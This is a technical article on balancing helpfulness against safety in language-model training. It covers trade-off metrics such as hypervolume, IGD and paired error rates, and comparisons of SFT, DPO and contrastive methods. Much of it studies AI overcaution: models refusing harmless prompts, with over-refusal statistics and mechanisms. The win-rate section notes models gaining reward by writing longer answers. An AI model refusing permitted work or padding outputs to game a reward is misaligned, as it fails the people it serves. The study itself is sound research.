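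In a more controlled test, Swamy and colleagues compared DPO on a fixed dataset of summaries with a version that sampled new summaries from the model and ranked them with a reward model. Both versions used the same loss, form of penalty and starting model, and the reward model was trained on the same human labels. The version with new samples still performed clearly better. The direction of the KL divergence was the same in both, so it cannot explain the gap. They found most support for the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn more from the same labels than a language model can.

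The direction of the KL divergence changes the balance even for a perfect model when training has two targets that no single model can match. Suppose a developer wants one model close to both the helpful model and the safe model in the table. Minimising the average forward KL from the two gives their arithmetic mixture, with C at 0.03. Minimising the average reverse KL gives their geometric mixture, with C at 0.69. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites a general version of the second result, that the logarithmic pool is the distribution with the lowest average KL divergence to the experts' forecasts. The choice of direction therefore determines whether the combined model alternates between the bare answer and the refusal or usually gives the careful answer.

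## How is a trade-off between goals measured?

Researchers usually score a model on each goal separately, average the scores over many prompts, and plot the averages as a point. A model that averages 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety is plotted at (0.8, 0.3). If another model scores higher on both goals, it is better. If it is safer but less helpful, ranking the two models requires an assumption about what counts as good, and the common measures are based on different assumptions.

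### Dominance and the Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model dominates. Suppose one model scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and a second scores 0.5 and 0.6. Neither dominates the other, so both are on the front. A third model with scores of 0.7 and 0.5 is also on the front, because it is safer than the first and more helpful than the second. A fourth with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 is off the front, because the third is better on both goals.

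Nobody knows the true Pareto front for a language model, because finding it would require comparing every model that training could produce. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) follow the usual practice of pooling the results of every method they compared and discarding the dominated ones. "Pareto-optimal" then means only that no other tested model dominates this one, and a model can lose that status when a new method is tested.

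### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarises a set of models in one number. With two goals, it is the area that the set dominates, measured from a reference point that represents a very poor result. With the reference point at (0, 0), the helpful model covers a rectangle of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the safe model one of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The rectangles overlap by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so together they cover 0.39. The middle model adds only the part of its rectangle that the other two don't cover, a 0.2 × 0.2 square, which raises the total to 0.43.

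A set of models that completely dominates another always has a larger hypervolume. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that many other measures lack this property.

The percentage difference in hypervolume, however, depends heavily on the reference point. In the example, the middle model raises the hypervolume by about 10 per cent. If the reference point were (0.4, 0.2), the first two models would cover 0.07 and the middle model would still add 0.04, a rise of 57 per cent. Tan and colleagues report that on one safety dataset their training method achieved a hypervolume about 31.7 per cent higher than a rival's. That percentage depends partly on their reference point, which was the worst score on each goal in any of their experiments.

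The reference point can even change which set has the larger hypervolume. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives an example in which lower scores are better. One set contains two extreme solutions, (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other contains four solutions between them. The set of four has the larger hypervolume, 19 to 11, when the reference point is (6, 6), but the set of two does, 96 to 94, when the point is (11, 11). Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing the point. Lee and colleagues take the worst score of any method on each goal and subtract a tenth of the range.

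### Distance, spread and compliance

Inverted generational distance (IGD) measures how far a set of models $A$ is from a reference front $R$. For each point on the front, it finds the nearest model in the set, and then it averages those distances:

$$\text{IGD}(A, R) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \min_{a \in A} d(r, a)$$

A lower IGD is better. If the reference front consists of the helpful, safe and middle models, a set with only the helpful and safe models has a distance of zero to those two points and about 0.22 to the middle one. Its IGD is the average of the three distances, about 0.07.

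Since the reference front usually comes from the methods under comparison, a method's score depends on its competitors. In an example from the same 2020 review, a set of three evenly spaced solutions beats a set of two by 1.41 to 2.12. When a third set with solutions close to those of the second is added to the comparison, the second set beats the first by 1.72 to 1.82, although neither has changed. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) builds its front from the seven methods it compares, so its IGD scores have the same weakness. IGD can also conflict with dominance, because it penalises a model for being far from a reference point even on a goal where the model is better than that point. *Speeding up Local Search for the Indicator-based Subset Selection Problem by a Candidate List Strategy* (2025) mentions IGD+, a corrected version that measures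 distance differently to avoid this.

Maximum spread measures how wide a range of trade-offs the models offer. Tan and colleagues take the gap between the highest and lowest scores on each goal, square the gaps, average the squares and take the square root. The three example models span 0.3 on each goal, so their spread is 0.3. Spread means little unless the models are also good. Two poor models at (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) would have a spread of 0.5, even though the helpful model dominates one and the safe model dominates the other.

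Preference compliance applies to models that take objective weights as an input. Tan and colleagues define it as the average cosine similarity between the weights a user requests and the scores the model achieves. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths, so with equal weights, a model that scores (0.1, 0.1) gets the same perfect compliance score as one that scores (0.9, 0.9).

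The measure also barely penalises a model for ignoring the weights. Tan and colleagues varied the weight on one goal over six values from 0.1 to 0.9. A model that scored equally on both goals whatever the weights would average 0.90 across these values, so their reported compliance of above 0.9 is weak evidence that users can control the model. Lee and colleagues warn of a similar problem with a measure of how evenly a model serves different weightings, which can be high even when the model ignores them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* proposes rank correlation instead, which tests more directly whether results move in the same order as the weights.

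### Why averages mislead

All these measures usually start from averages over prompts, which can hide whether individual outputs balance the goals. Suppose three possible responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two goals. A model that alternates equally between the first two responses has an average score of (0.5, 0.5), while a model that always gives the third has an average of (0.4, 0.4). The alternating model scores higher on both goals but never produces a balanced output. The ideal SFT model has this flaw if half of its demonstrations are bare answers and half are refusals.

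*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the problem as a choice of whether to average the scores before or after combining them into one value. In its example, one policy yields (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, another always yields (1, 1), and the value of a result is the product of its two scores. Averaging before multiplying gives the first policy a value of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, while multiplying before averaging gives it 0. The second policy has a value of 1 either way.

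Averaging results before valuing them makes sense if they accumulate for the same person, whose gains can offset their losses. If each result goes to a different person, the survey recommends valuing each one before averaging. Most chatbot answers are closer to the second case, since a user who receives a useless refusal gains nothing from somebody else's complete answer. The safe-completion reward that Yuan and colleagues use values each answer before averaging, so an unsafe answer to one prompt and an unhelpful refusal of another both score badly.

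A simple remedy is to report the share of outputs that pass on both goals. Separate pass rates do not determine this share. If 70 per cent of outputs pass on helpfulness and 70 per cent pass on safety, the share that passes on both could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. At a pass mark of 0.4, the steady model in the example always passes on both goals and the alternating model never does. At 0.5, neither model ever does, so a study that reports this share should also show how it changes with the pass mark.

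*GTAlign* (2025) compares two methods on each test case and counts how often each dominates the other, so it needs no pass mark. The count leaves out cases where neither dominates, which could be most of them when the goals conflict. Hypervolume cannot replace these checks because, as *GraphAllocBench* (2026) points out, a system that comes close to the ideal front only some of the time can still have a high hypervolume.

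### Paired error rates

Safety studies often measure the two goals on different prompts. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts to which it gives an unsafe response. Lower is better for both. A model that refuses every prompt has a harmful compliance rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate is informative alone.

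In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both rates for 21 open-weight models. They used four sets of test prompts and had two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, classify each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table shows some of their results on OR-Bench, a set that includes harmless prompts resembling dangerous ones, with the Llama model as judge.

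| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The first model dominates the other four. Airavata refuses two harmless prompts in five and still gives an unsafe response to more than one harmful prompt in ten. Across all 21 models, the correlation between these two rates was −0.03, so how often a model refuses harmless prompts is almost no help in predicting how often it responds unsafely to harmful ones.

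This does not mean that a developer can reduce one rate without affecting the other, because the models differ in size, data and training, and a better-trained model can have lower rates of both errors. A trade-off is easier to see when only the training of a single model changes. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, DPO on helpfulness pairs made the model less safe, and DPO on safety pairs made it less helpful.

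The rates also depend on the test set. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1 per cent of harmless prompts on OR-Bench, and 2.8, 4.2 and 17.1 per cent on three other sets. The choice of judge had little effect on over-refusal, where the two judges' rates had a correlation of 0.990. For harmful compliance the correlation was only 0.356. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on a set of prompts about hate speech was 0.11 per cent under one judge and 1.12 per cent under the other. The judges differed mainly on responses that mixed some help with a disclaimer, which are common when a model's output has to serve both goals.

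One of the researchers checked 50 cases of disagreement by hand and agreed with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. The researcher must therefore have agreed with both judges in at least 38 cases, which is odd if the judges disagreed. The researcher may have treated refusals and safe answers as the same. Either way, the check is weak evidence of which judge is better at spotting unsafe responses.

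### Win rates

A win rate needs no absolute scale, because the judge only has to pick the better of two responses. If the trained model is compared with the model from before training, a win rate of 50 per cent means no overall change. Measuring a separate win rate for each goal shows whether training improved both or improved one and worsened the other.

A single win rate for several goals depends on a weighting that the number doesn't show. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reports win rates from a judge that considers both harmlessness and helpfulness but prioritises harmlessness. A more cautious model could win more often under this judge and lose under one that prioritised helpfulness. The paper also plots separate scores for the two goals at five weightings, alongside the scores of the model before training, so readers can compare the gain on one goal with any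 loss on the other.

Win rates also don't measure the size of a win. A model that is slightly better on 60 per cent of prompts and dangerously worse on the rest has a win rate of 60 per cent.

Judges and reward models may also favour long responses. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier finding that most of the reward gained in RLHF for helpfulness came from longer responses, and that rewarding length alone recovered most of RLHF's improvement over SFT. A model can therefore seem to become more helpful at the expense of brevity when it has mainly learned to write more.

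### Predicting a trade-off before training

Measuring a trade-off after training takes a lot of compute, because each weighting needs a separate model. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether two measurements that take little compute could predict the trade-off. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other goals and trained models at several weightings, using a version of DPO with an objective weight. A weight near one puts most of the emphasis on helpfulness, and a weight near zero puts it on the second goal.

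Four of the pairs came from HelpSteer, where people scored the responses, and three from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored them. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset, Llama 2 on HelpSteer and Alpaca on UltraFeedback. They started each time from an SFT model trained on the responses preferred for helpfulness.

The researchers first measured the conflict rate, excluding ties. Their second measurement was the correlation between scores on the two goals. To calculate it, they had the SFT model answer each of 400 test prompts once and used a reward model to score every answer on both goals. They expected a low conflict rate and a high correlation to mean that training could improve both goals together. The last column of the table shows where training improved both goals compared with the SFT model. For verbosity, they trained separate models towards longer and shorter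 responses.

| Dataset and second goal | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both goals improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | all |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | all |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer responses | −0.16 | 0.23 | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer: shorter responses | 0.16 | 0.77 | none |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | none |
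| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 0.16 | none |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | none |

On HelpSteer, the predictions largely held. With a weight of 0.1, correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702. The goal of shorter responses had the highest conflict rate and produced a clear trade-off. Low weights made responses more concise and less helpful, and high weights did the opposite. The weight was not always a reliable control, though, because in the models trained for helpfulness and correctness, helpfulness was highest when its weight was lowest.

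The predictions failed on UltraFeedback, where the second goal got worse at every weight despite high correlations and moderate conflict rates. The responses also became very long and repetitive. The SFT model averaged 234 words, while some trained models averaged more than 900 and repeated a sequence of four tokens in over 95 per cent of their responses.

Tsoi and Dönmez then generated new responses from the same models with settings that discourage repetition. The UltraFeedback responses became 59 per cent shorter on average, and the trained models' scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on both goals. When the SFT model used the same settings, the trained models now beat it on both helpfulness and honesty at every weight. The same was true of helpfulness and instruction-following. Truthfulness still fell at every weight, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574. Much, but not all, of the apparent conflict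 therefore depended on how the models generated text.

The new settings also weaken the result for HelpSteer. The average scores hardly changed, but the SFT model's helpfulness fell slightly, and the models trained for complexity or for longer responses now score higher than the SFT model on both goals at every weight. Neither measurement had predicted such a consistent improvement. Only the pair with a conflict rate of 0.77 still showed the expected trade-off.

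The same reward model scored both versions, so the comparison does not show whether the less repetitive responses were better or merely suited that model. Tsoi and Dönmez say an independent evaluator would have to settle this. They also suggest that GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback follow length more closely than the human scores in HelpSteer do, as HelpSteer has a separate score for verbosity. The comparison between datasets cannot isolate the effect of human labelling, because the two also differ in their goals and base models.

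Another weakness of the correlation is that it reflects differences between prompts as well as between answers, because the SFT model answers each prompt only once. Answers to easy questions may score high on both goals even if, for the same question, a different answer would score best on each goal. The conflict rate avoids this problem by comparing responses to the same prompt, but it counts a slight disagreement as much as a severe one.

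To test the effect of the conflict rate more directly, Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the reward model for the second goal on either only the conflicting pairs or only the others. For instruction-following, retraining on the conflicting pairs brought the results close to a trade-off. At low weights, instruction-following rose slightly above the SFT model's level and helpfulness fell slightly below it. The two subsets differed in size and content, so the conflict rate may not have caused the change.

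### Covering more weightings with the same models

Tsoi and Dönmez also tested two ways of handling a new weighting without training another model. They trained models to balance helpfulness and harmlessness at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For the weights halfway between these, they either used the nearest existing model or merged the two neighbouring models by averaging their parameters. They compared both methods with a model trained directly at the new weight. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored harm, with lower harm scores being better.

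Overall, merged models scored closer to the directly trained models than the nearest existing model did. Their average distance was 1.11 points for helpfulness and 1.18 for harm, compared with 1.06 and 2.32 for the nearest existing model. At a weight of 0.5, the merged model nearly matched the directly trained one, scoring 3.51 for helpfulness and 8.09 for harm, compared with 3.46 and 7.94. At a weight of 0.9, their helpfulness scores differed by about two points.

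However, a large distance does not mean a worse model. The existing model at 0.6 was both more helpful and less harmful than the model trained directly at 0.7, scoring 4.47 for helpfulness and 9.86 for harm, compared with 3.54 and 10.58. Likewise, the existing model at 0.2 dominated the one trained directly at 0.1, and the existing model at 0.8 dominated the one trained directly at 0.9. Three of the five directly trained models were therefore off the Pareto front. Each came from a single training run, so chance may explain some of this, but a developer should check whether an existing model already does better before training a new one.

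### Tension inside reward models

Many of these measurements rely on reward models, which can themselves perform poorly when goals compete. Tanwar and Atanasova found that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than specialised ones. They trained 54 reward models from six small language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, with three runs per model on each of three kinds of data: helpfulness, harmlessness and both.

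One way to measure the trade-off is to check how much of the specialists' ability the mixed models keep. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got 57 per cent right on helpfulness tasks and 62 per cent on harmlessness tasks. Even when a mixed model ranked the responses correctly, its scores tended to be closer to zero, which gives a weaker signal for training a chatbot.

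This standard is demanding because the two specialists often make opposite mistakes. When they do, one or the other is right on almost every item, and the mixed model has to match whichever is right. The results on XSTest, which includes both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, show how misleading this standard can be. The table gives the percentage of items on which each kind of reward model preferred the right response.

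| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7 | 5.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5 | 91.4 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 |

In each column, a specialised model scores higher than the mixed models, but only the mixed models do reasonably well in both. The harmlessness models nearly always prefer a refusal, and the helpfulness models nearly always prefer an answer. The mixed models are clearly the best of the three for training a chatbot to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

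Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the tension inside the models. They identified the neurons (individual units of the network) that were most active on each kind of data. About half were the same for both goals. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models cut accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal changed accuracy by about one point or less.

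The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed models. On harmlessness tasks, the two specialists' activity tended to push results in opposite directions, which suggests that the goals compete for the same neurons. Helpfulness tasks showed almost no consistent pattern, so the evidence for competition comes mainly from the harmlessness tasks. Much larger reward models might behave differently, because they have more room to represent the goals separately.

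Training a reward model on both goals need not be a disadvantage if the model scores each goal separately. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, trains a shared network with separate outputs for helpfulness and safety, plus a combined score whose weighting depends on the request. It reports better results than with common alternatives, including a model that outputs only one score, and attributes the advantage to training the outputs together. Separate scores also let developers see which goal a response failed on.

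## Which method better balances safety against helpfulness?

SFT is usually the more efficient way to make a model refuse harmful requests. Preference optimisation after SFT often removes some of the unnecessary refusals that SFT introduces, but the gain is small in some studies and hard to interpret in others. The choice of harmless prompts in the training data can matter as much as the method.

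### Why correct labels still produce over-refusal

A model fine-tuned on harmful prompts paired with refusals and ordinary prompts paired with helpful answers may later refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. This can happen even when every training label is correct. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and calls such prompts seemingly toxic.

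This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A training step that makes a refusal more likely on one prompt also changes its probability on others. For a small step of size $\eta$ on a harmful prompt $x$ with refusal $y$, the effect on another prompt $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

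Each gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction of parameter change that raises that log probability fastest. If the two directions are similar, their product is positive and the refusal spreads to $x'$. If they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on $x'$.

Lu and colleagues measured a related similarity between harmful, seemingly toxic and ordinary prompts. Harmful and seemingly toxic prompts were highly similar, and SFT hardly changed this. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate for seemingly toxic prompts rose above 20 per cent. For part of its training, the smallest model had about a 10 per cent probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

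Refusals may spread so easily to other prompts because they are all alike. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that the gradients from harmful prompts in Llama-2-7B-Chat pointed in similar directions, so their effects add up over many examples. Helpful answers vary more, and their gradients were more scattered. The gradients from harmful examples were also closer to those for refusing a borderline prompt than to those for answering it correctly. Learning to refuse harmful requests therefore also pushed the model towards refusing borderline ones.

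The same researchers plotted the model's internal representations of the prompts. Harmful and borderline prompts formed separate groups at layer 13 of 32 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. This suggests that the model represents the difference and then partly loses it. However, a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of a representation, so the model may still distinguish prompts that overlap in the plot.

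Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied which parts of a prompt become linked to refusal. One of their harmful prompts asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. The phrase "Can you help me" and the request to create a video are harmless, but SFT links the whole prompt to a refusal. The researchers call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to keep only the harmless parts. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6 per cent of the rewritten prompts before SFT on refusals alone and all of them afterwards. When harmless prompts with helpful answers carried 80 per cent of the weight in the loss, the model still refused 71 per cent. It refused 45 per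 cent when GPT-4o rewrote the prompts more loosely, for example by asking only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

### Choosing the harmless examples

Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 harmless prompts built from refusal triggers. After supervised fine-tuning with the Alpaca examples, the Llama 3 model refused 96 per cent of school mathematics problems and almost every prompt in a hard subset of OR-Bench. With the 248 prompts, it refused 1 per cent of the mathematics problems and 59 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts. These results suggest that ordinary instructions give limited protection against unnecessary refusals because they don't resemble the harmful prompts.

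Training with the matched prompts left the model somewhat less safe than training with Alpaca. It complied with 8.0 per cent of one set of harmful requests, compared with 1.4 per cent after training with Alpaca and 86 per cent before any safety training. Over-refusal also remained well above its original level of 17 per cent on the OR-Bench subset.

A model that refuses nearly all mathematics problems is an extreme case, and the researchers identified refusals only by keyword search. Lu and colleagues also mixed Alpaca examples with refusals, but their Llama 3 model refused only 21 per cent of the borderline prompts in XSTest. The difference between the two sets of harmless examples is therefore more informative than the refusal rates.

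Xue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, like imitation, can cause over-refusal. They used a reward that checks responses against rules. Their model refused 98 per cent of the hard OR-Bench prompts when Alpaca supplied the harmless data, and 57 per cent when the matched prompts did. DPO should have a similar effect if every training pair prefers a refusal. Adding harmless prompts on which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal can counteract this, because the DPO loss then lowers the refusal's probability directly, which SFT on a helpful answer does only indirectly.

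### What contrastive training changes

Contrastive training tries to stop refusals from spreading to borderline prompts by changing how the model represents prompts. It moves representations of the same kind of prompt closer together and those of harmful and borderline prompts further apart. DPO is described in similar language, but it compares responses rather than prompts.

Lu and colleagues add a contrastive stage before SFT, applied to a middle layer of the model, using 250 borderline prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. They prove, under several simplifying assumptions, that separating the representations of the two kinds of prompt lowers an upper bound on the similarity between their gradients. Later training on refusals should therefore affect borderline prompts less. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, with answer quality measured as a win rate against the model trained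 with SFT alone.

| Training | XSTest prompts answered | OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66% | 34% | 95% | 50.0% |
| SFT with borderline prompts added | 74% | 53% | 95% | 49.9% |
| Contrastive stage, then SFT | 93% | 71% | 94% | 45.8% |

The OR-Bench result is more convincing than the XSTest result because the contrastive stage used the XSTest prompts as training data. Adding borderline prompts to the SFT data helped, but less than using them for contrastive training. The contrastive stage seems to have lowered answer quality somewhat, but it barely affected safety.

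Besides using contrastive training, Chen and colleagues remove the part of each borderline prompt's gradient that lies along the main directions of the refusal gradients. Most of the improvement came from plain SFT on 500 examples, including 100 borderline prompts with helpful answers. This raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 26 to 66 per cent. Adding contrastive training alone brought the share to 69 per cent, gradient removal alone to 72 per cent, and both together to 77 per cent.

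On CoCoNot, a benchmark that supplied no training prompts, SFT raised the share from 72 to 88 per cent, and the full method raised it to 90 per cent. Llama-2-7B-Chat was unusually cautious to begin with, so it had a lot of over-refusal to remove. Still, the result shows that SFT can reduce over-refusal as well as cause it, depending on the training examples.

### An early comparison in six languages

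*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Cohere and its research arm, was one of the first careful comparisons of SFT and DPO for balancing safety against helpfulness. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Safety examples made up 15 per cent of the data and general requests the rest. Two language models supplied most of the responses, and GPT-4 chose the better one in each pair.

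SFT used the preferred responses from the same pairs as DPO, which started from either the SFT model or the original model. SFT reduced harmful outputs by 56.6 per cent relative to the original model, and SFT followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7 per cent. On general requests, the SFT model had a win rate of 67.4 per cent against the original, and the model trained with both methods had a win rate of 71 per cent. DPO alone reached only 48 per cent, so it did no better than the original model.

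Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by DPO gives the best balance. The evidence for this is thin, since adding DPO raised the win rate by 3.6 points but lowered harm reduction by 1.9 points. Native speakers who rated a sample of the outputs found a slightly larger loss of safety, judging 56.7 per cent of the original model's outputs harmful, 25.6 per cent after SFT and 30.5 per cent after DPO was added. GPT-4 judged far fewer outputs harmful but ranked the three models in the same order.

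Changing the safety data could reverse that order. The researchers also trained versions with safety data covering only local harms, which depend on a particular culture or history, such as an insult aimed at a group in one country. On prompts about local harms, 10.9 per cent of the SFT model's outputs were harmful, compared with 7.6 per cent after DPO. On prompts about harms that people recognise everywhere, the figures were 11.0 and 8.0 per cent. When training covered both kinds of harm, the two methods differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points on either set of prompts.

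The study also provides little evidence about over-refusal, because its general test consisted of everyday requests, which a cautious model is less likely to refuse than a harmless question about bleach.

### Preference training as a remedy for over-refusal

When Cohere developed its Command A models, released in 2025, it found preference tuning crucial for limiting over-refusal but less efficient than SFT at making the models safer. The pattern held at both 8 billion and 111 billion parameters. This evidence comes from product development, so it is weaker than a controlled comparison, but it covers a much larger model than the academic studies do.

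Cohere trained specialised models, including one for safety, and later merged them. In the preference stage for the safety model, it used SFT to reinforce safety and preference optimisation to reinforce helpfulness, giving the two losses equal weight. For the preference loss, Cohere chose IPO, a method related to DPO that performed about as well in its tests.

The training data also included harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones in vocabulary and structure, much like the prompts Xue and colleagues built from refusal triggers. The finished Command A refused 1.1 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Cohere credits the largest overall improvement in safety and helpfulness to a final phase that combined SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so the safety model's training explains only part of that refusal rate.

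Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured the effect of each training stage. They turned harmful prompts into templates by removing the words that made them harmful, then filled the gaps with harmful or harmless content in many languages. This gave them harmless prompts that closely matched the harmful ones. They trained the models with SFT on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, then with DPO on pairs sampled from the SFT model. The table gives their results, as percentages, for four models that were already instruction-tuned.

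| Model | Harmful compliance: before | After SFT | After DPO | Over-refusal: before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |

SFT made three of the four models much safer, but the same three refused more harmless prompts afterwards. DPO then reduced over-refusal in all four, usually with a further gain in safety. A likely reason is that pairs sampled from the SFT model can include its own unnecessary refusals as rejected responses, so DPO corrects mistakes the model actually makes. For Olmo, DPO reversed only about a third of the increase in over-refusal that followed SFT.

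The results on OR-Bench, whose prompts did not come from the templates, are less favourable. DPO raised refusals there in three of the five runs, including one that started from a base model. Olmo's refusal rate rose from 26.4 per cent after SFT to 49.8 per cent after DPO. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about 20 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts are harmful and deserve a refusal. Even if the SFT model had answered all of these and the DPO model had refused them all, that would explain only about 20 of the 23 points. At least some of the improvement on the matched prompts therefore did not carry over to other borderline requests.

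Native or fluent speakers with safety expertise checked a sample of the matched prompts and agreed with only 65 per cent of the harmless labels, so some of the recorded over-refusal may have been sensible caution. The models trained with DPO had also received more training than those that stopped after SFT.

### Did DPO teach a Hausa model when to refuse?

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., October 2026) reported one of the sharpest differences between the two methods. The researchers machine-translated an English safety dataset into Hausa, a major West African language. Human editors corrected 3,000 examples, and another 7,000 remained uncorrected. The researchers ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either the corrected examples or all 10,000, then applied DPO to each SFT model.

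Gemini judged the models' responses to 500 harmful and 200 benign prompts. A response scored 1 for quality if its Hausa was good, 0.5 if awkward and 0 if poor. Partial answers received half credit for helpfulness.

| Training | Benign prompts wrongly refused | Helpfulness on benign prompts | Quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in Hausa | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT on 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
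| SFT on 3,000, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT on 10,000, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

All five models scored 100 per cent for refusing harmful prompts, but a model could score without refusing, because the judge assessed only whether each response was safe, and incoherent text usually is. When a user asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original model wrote a confused description of the shop. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the original model looked safe mainly because it could barely write Hausa.

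They interpret the other results to mean that SFT teaches the model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse. On that reading, DPO cut wrong refusals from 40.5 to 11.0 per cent by making the model better at judging when to refuse, and the drop in quality from 0.238 to 0.023 was a side effect.

A simpler explanation that also fits the scores is that DPO undid the SFT. After DPO on the corrected examples, the model scored almost the same as the original model on every measure in the table. The difference in wrong refusals, 9.6 against 11.0 per cent, is about three prompts out of 200. A model that had learned when to refuse should still refuse harmful requests clearly, but in the published examples both DPO models answered a question about stealing candles with incoherent text about the shop, much as the original model had. When asked about a Hausa food, the original model and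 both DPO models switched to Chinese, while the SFT models replied in Hausa.

DPO can lower the probability of chosen responses along with rejected ones, so it could have suppressed the fluent Hausa that SFT had taught. A technical error, such as loading the DPO changes onto the original model instead of the SFT model, would produce the same pattern. The scores don't show which explanation is correct, but both fit the examples better than the idea that DPO improved the model's judgement.

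With all 10,000 examples, SFT led to far fewer wrong refusals and better Hausa, while DPO's results hardly changed. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that the uncorrected pairs compare two safe responses of different quality, which gives DPO little information about when to refuse. That may be true, but extra data would also have made no visible difference if DPO had returned both models to their starting point. SFT may have benefited because the new examples were more varied, or because some of the safe responses were helpful answers rather than refusals.

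### When the model hardly ever refuses

DPO can also fail to add safety. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts that did not make a Brazilian Portuguese model safer. The model had 1.7 billion parameters and complied with almost every harmful request. Two attempts used existing preference data, and the third paired good refusals with the model's own harmful answers.

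In the attempt with the model's own answers, the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts, although its training results had looked completely successful. During training, it ranked nearly every pair correctly, and the chosen refusals had an average reward of 0.85 at $\beta = 0.1$. This corresponds to an increase of 8.5 in log probability, so a typical refusal had become about 5,000 times as likely. A refusal that starts out extremely unlikely can remain so even after an increase of this size. The increase may also come mostly from later words in the refusal, with little change to the opening words that determine whether the model starts to refuse.

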